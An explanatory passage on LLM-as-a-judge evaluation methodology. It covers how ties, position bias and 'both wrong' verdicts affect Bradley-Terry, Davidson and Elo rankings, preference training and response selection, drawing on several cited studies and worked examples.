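Position bias can produce more of these ties even when average accuracy is the same. Suppose one judge picks the better response 60% of the time in either order. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent, they will conflict on 48% of pairs. Another judge always picks the better response when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. It is also right 60% of the time on average, but its verdicts conflict on 80% of pairs.

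In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge each pair four times, using two wordings of the prompt and showing the responses in both orders. At a temperature of zero, the vote split two to two on 929 pairs, and on 905 of these the judge had chosen whichever response came first in all four calls.

The apparent effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 depended on how these even splits were counted. The lower temperature raised their share from 19% to 39%. The judge's accuracy fell by 1.9 points if an even split counted as no decision, and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 9.84-point difference between them was.

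Worked examples can also produce more of these splits. When Feng and colleagues replaced paraphrased prompts with prompts that contained examples in an exploratory comparison, even splits rose from 27.9% to 36.9%, and Qwen's verdicts depended more on position. Zheng and colleagues had found that examples made older judges more consistent, so the effect probably varies by judge. An evaluator who records conflicting verdicts as ties could easily mistake such a rise for evidence that the judge has learned to recognise ties.

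Letting the judge declare a tie can reduce the problem. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 336 pairs of translations that people had called ties. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could answer "same", it chose the first 220 times, the second 199 times and "same" 253 times. However, the tie rate on these pairs depended heavily on the prompt, with three similar wordings producing rates of 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6%.

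It is best to label conflicting verdicts separately, for example as "inconsistent", and to count a tie only when the judge declares one in both orders. The evaluator also needs a rule for pairs that get a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Dadkhahi and colleagues counted those as wins when they used only two verdicts per pair.

### The Bradley-Terry and Davidson models

With more than two models, evaluators usually turn the verdicts into ratings. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

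P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The strengths that best fit all the verdicts determine the ranking. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a model with strength π_i has a rating of 400 × log₁₀ π_i plus a constant.

This formula doesn't account for ties, so Chatbot Arena counted each one as half a win and half a loss (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*). In the example with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, this puts X 35 Elo points ahead of Y. Dropping the ties puts X 50 points ahead. Forcing the judge to pick a winner instead of declaring a tie puts X 100 points ahead if X is the more polished model, and 28 points behind if Y is.

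In 1970, Davidson extended the model with a parameter ν for how common ties are:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

When ν is 0, ties are impossible and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. In the example, the best fit makes X 4/3 times as strong as Y, with ν = 0.87. The fitted probabilities match the results exactly, with a 40% chance that X wins, 30% that it loses and 30% that it ties.

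For a single pair of models, Davidson's version gives the same rating gap as dropping the ties, because ν accounts for all of them. When several models share one ν, an unusually high number of ties between two models is evidence that they are close in strength. Ties become less likely slowly as the gap grows. With ν at 0.87, two equal models tie 30% of the time, and a model nine times as strong as its opponent ties 21% of the time.

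Ameli and colleagues fitted these models to 1.37 million comparisons of 129 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Models with a single tie parameter predicted ties poorly, with errors above 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors by two orders of magnitude. The top of the ranking was stable across the models, although lower places moved more. A better model of ties is therefore more useful for predicting how often two chatbots will tie than for finding the best chatbot.

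### Fitting the tie model to repeated verdicts

Dadkhahi and colleagues use a version of Davidson's formula to combine repeated verdicts on the same pair of responses. A majority vote ignores how clear the result is, treating 5 votes to 4 the same as 9 to 0.

The judge gives n verdicts, half in each order. If a, b and c are the numbers of votes for Response A, Response B and a tie, the method computes

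s = ½ log[(a + 1) / (b + 1)] and t = log[(c + 1) / (n + 1)]

Here s measures how far the votes favour A, and t rises with the share of ties. The probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to e^u, e^(−u) and e^η, where u = βs and η = η₀ + γt. A small set of human-labelled pairs, usually 50 to 100, determines β, η₀ and γ. The final verdict is the one with the smallest expected error. Confusing A with B counts as an error of 2, and confusing a winner with a tie counts as an error of 1.

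Suppose β = 1 and η = 0, and the judge votes 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for a tie. The probabilities are 36%, 30% and 33%. Choosing A has an expected error of 2 × 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.94, compared with 0.67 for a tie, so the verdict is a tie, although a majority vote would choose A. If the votes are 9, 0 and 3, the probabilities become 71%, 7% and 22%, and both methods choose A.

Factual questions from RewardBench 2 provide evidence about pairs in which both responses are wrong. Each question has one accepted response and three rejected ones, so a pair has no winner only when both responses were rejected. Such pairs made up 53.3% of the total. Gemini was prompted to answer "same" if the responses were equally good or bad, but a majority vote of its verdicts produced ties on only about 6% of pairs.

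With 12 verdicts per pair, the fitted method raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. A judge that always answered "tie" would have scored 53.3%, so most of the improvement could come from calling about the right number of ties, without much improvement in choosing which pairs to tie. The results were better in maths, where the method reached 72.3% and always answering "tie" would have scored 49.8%.

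The researchers also tried putting the human-labelled pairs into the prompt as worked examples. The fitted method did much better in the one comparison they report, which was on precise instructions. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the fitted method could use more verdicts per pair than the prompt with examples, which used only two. Still, an evaluator with 50 labelled pairs could try fitting these three numbers before making the prompt longer.

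### What draws show about the question

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are about equally good. After each game, the Elo system changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the changes and a draw counts as ½. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64, so with K = 32 a draw lowers its rating by about 4.5 points and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

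Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used three sets of arena votes, on chat, search and image questions, in which 30% to 40% of the results were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved prediction by a relative 1% to 3%, even though the results to predict still included draws. With Elo on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the draws themselves made the ratings slightly worse.

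Draws depended more on the question than on the models. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference.

Lee's results seem to contradict this. Across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. Differences between the two datasets may explain the disagreement. The stronger model in a typical pair in Lee's data won 82% of the votes that named a winner, and ties are rarer when the gap is that wide. Tang and colleagues also found slightly fewer draws in the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps.

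Their draw rate is so high that it probably includes "both are bad" votes as well as ordinary ties. If so, the combined count mixes questions that were too easy to separate the models with questions that neither model could answer.

### When forced winners do little harm to a ranking

There is good evidence that forcing a judge to pick a winner often does little damage to a ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had gpt-oss-20b compare models' answers on five benchmarks with known correct answers. The judge wasn't shown the correct answers and couldn't declare a tie. Remeli and Hardt fitted the Bradley-Terry model to its verdicts and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with the ranking by accuracy.

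In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The two rankings still correlated above 0.9 on four of the benchmarks, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When it instead marked each answer right or wrong separately, 38% of the SimpleQA pairs were in the wrong order.

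One reason is that a ranking can stay correct despite a lot of bias when the models differ clearly. In the example with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, X stays ahead if it gets more than a third of the forced ties. With 36 wins and 34 losses, it would need more than 47% of them. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which made the ranking easier. On one benchmark, including those models lowered the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) only from 0.85 to 0.82.

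The forced verdicts also tended to favour the more accurate model. A ranking based only on comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong put 84% of model pairs in the correct order. This is partly because less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer, a fault called "echo", and judges chose answers with echo less often. When Remeli and Hardt added echo to one answer, the chance that the judge o3 chose that answer fell from 65% to 29%. Echo had no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct.

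So the surface features that decided these pairs happened to correlate with accuracy. That correlation could disappear if a developer trained a weak model to write clean, confident answers, and the study didn't include models optimised to win comparisons. Forcing the judge to pick a winner in these pairs also added noise. When Remeli and Hardt kept only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 7.4% to 3.4% on school maths and from 7.7% to 3.8% on a set of reasoning tasks. On two smaller benchmarks, this filtering left too few pairs to show a benefit.

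### Selecting a response or training on the preference

A ranking adds up hundreds of verdicts, so an error that favours X on one question can cancel one that favours Y on another. Errors don't cancel this way when a system uses a judge to choose which response to show a user, because each choice depends on a single verdict.

In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Across all the responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences in overall response quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

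Too many ties can also make selection worse. On the 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 judged both ways, direct comparison produced far fewer ties than separate scores and raised the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the task easier. A judge should name a winner when there is a real difference, but if both responses are wrong, naming a winner gives the user a wrong answer. A "both wrong" verdict lets the system generate another response or ask a person.

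Training on a judge's verdicts can teach a model the judge's consistent biases. Developers often train a reward model, which scores responses, with the Bradley-Terry formula, setting π = e^r, where r is the reward. Suppose the 30 ties are all pairs of equally wrong answers, and a judge that must choose a winner picks the more polished answer in 24 of them. If polish is the only difference the reward model can learn from, the best fit gives the more polished answers an extra reward of log(24/6) = 1.39. If coin tosses decided these ties instead, the expected split would be even, which corresponds to an extra reward of zero.

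Those forced verdicts between two wrong responses add 9 points to one model's win rate. Training on them teaches the model to prefer polished wrong answers, and that preference may carry over to other questions.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so developers commonly discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes versions of DPO that can keep them, including one that uses Davidson's formula. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties in preference modelling, but its experiments had no ties labelled by people.

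Even with these methods, a model trained on a tie between two wrong answers learns only that they deserve the same reward, not that both are wrong. A developer can leave such pairs out or, better, match each wrong answer with a correct one. Yao and colleagues found that when one wrong answer is much less wrong than the other, it can still be a useful winner.

### Why "both wrong" needs its own count

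Two evaluations can have the same wins, losses and ties but very different accuracy. In this table, every win is a correct answer beating a wrong one, and the evaluations differ only in how many of the 30 ties are between two correct answers.

| | All 30 ties are both right | All 30 ties are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X's accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Y's accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| X's win rate, ties as half-wins | 55% | 55% |
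| X's win rate, ties dropped | 57.1% | 57.1% |

A win rate compares the models only with each other. Remeli and Hardt point out that a Bradley-Terry ranking has the same limit and "does not detect collective incompetence".

Researchers often combine ordinary ties and "both bad" votes even when their data separates them. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) counts both types of vote from Chatbot Arena as half a win. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) lists 16,093 ties and 11,594 "both bad" votes in one arena dataset, then merges them to test different treatments. "Both bad" votes made up 42% of the combined total.

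Merging "both are bad" votes with ordinary ties can also change a model's rating when the model itself hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that as Chatbot Arena voters became stricter, the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Suppose a model wins 64% of its comparisons with no ties, and voters then start rejecting both answers in a fifth of comparisons, regardless of which answer would have won. If each rejection counts as half a win, the model's win rate falls to 61.2%.

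Relative scores can also rise even when the share of comparisons with two bad answers does not fall. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of comparisons at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Rising standards explain much of why this share did not fall, but a leaderboard of win rates would show only the improvement in relative scores.

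A fuller report on the 100 questions might list 40 wins for X, 30 wins for Y, 12 ties with both right, 15 ties with both wrong and 3 pairs with conflicting verdicts. Pairs like the chicken example, where both responses are wrong but one wins, also belong in the both-wrong count, because the win counts don't show that the winning response was wrong.

The judge's errors affect this count too, but the count can be corrected the same way as a reported accuracy. Suppose a judge correctly labels half of all both-wrong pairs and mislabels 5% of the other pairs as both wrong. If it labels 18.5% of all pairs as both wrong, the corrected share is 30%.
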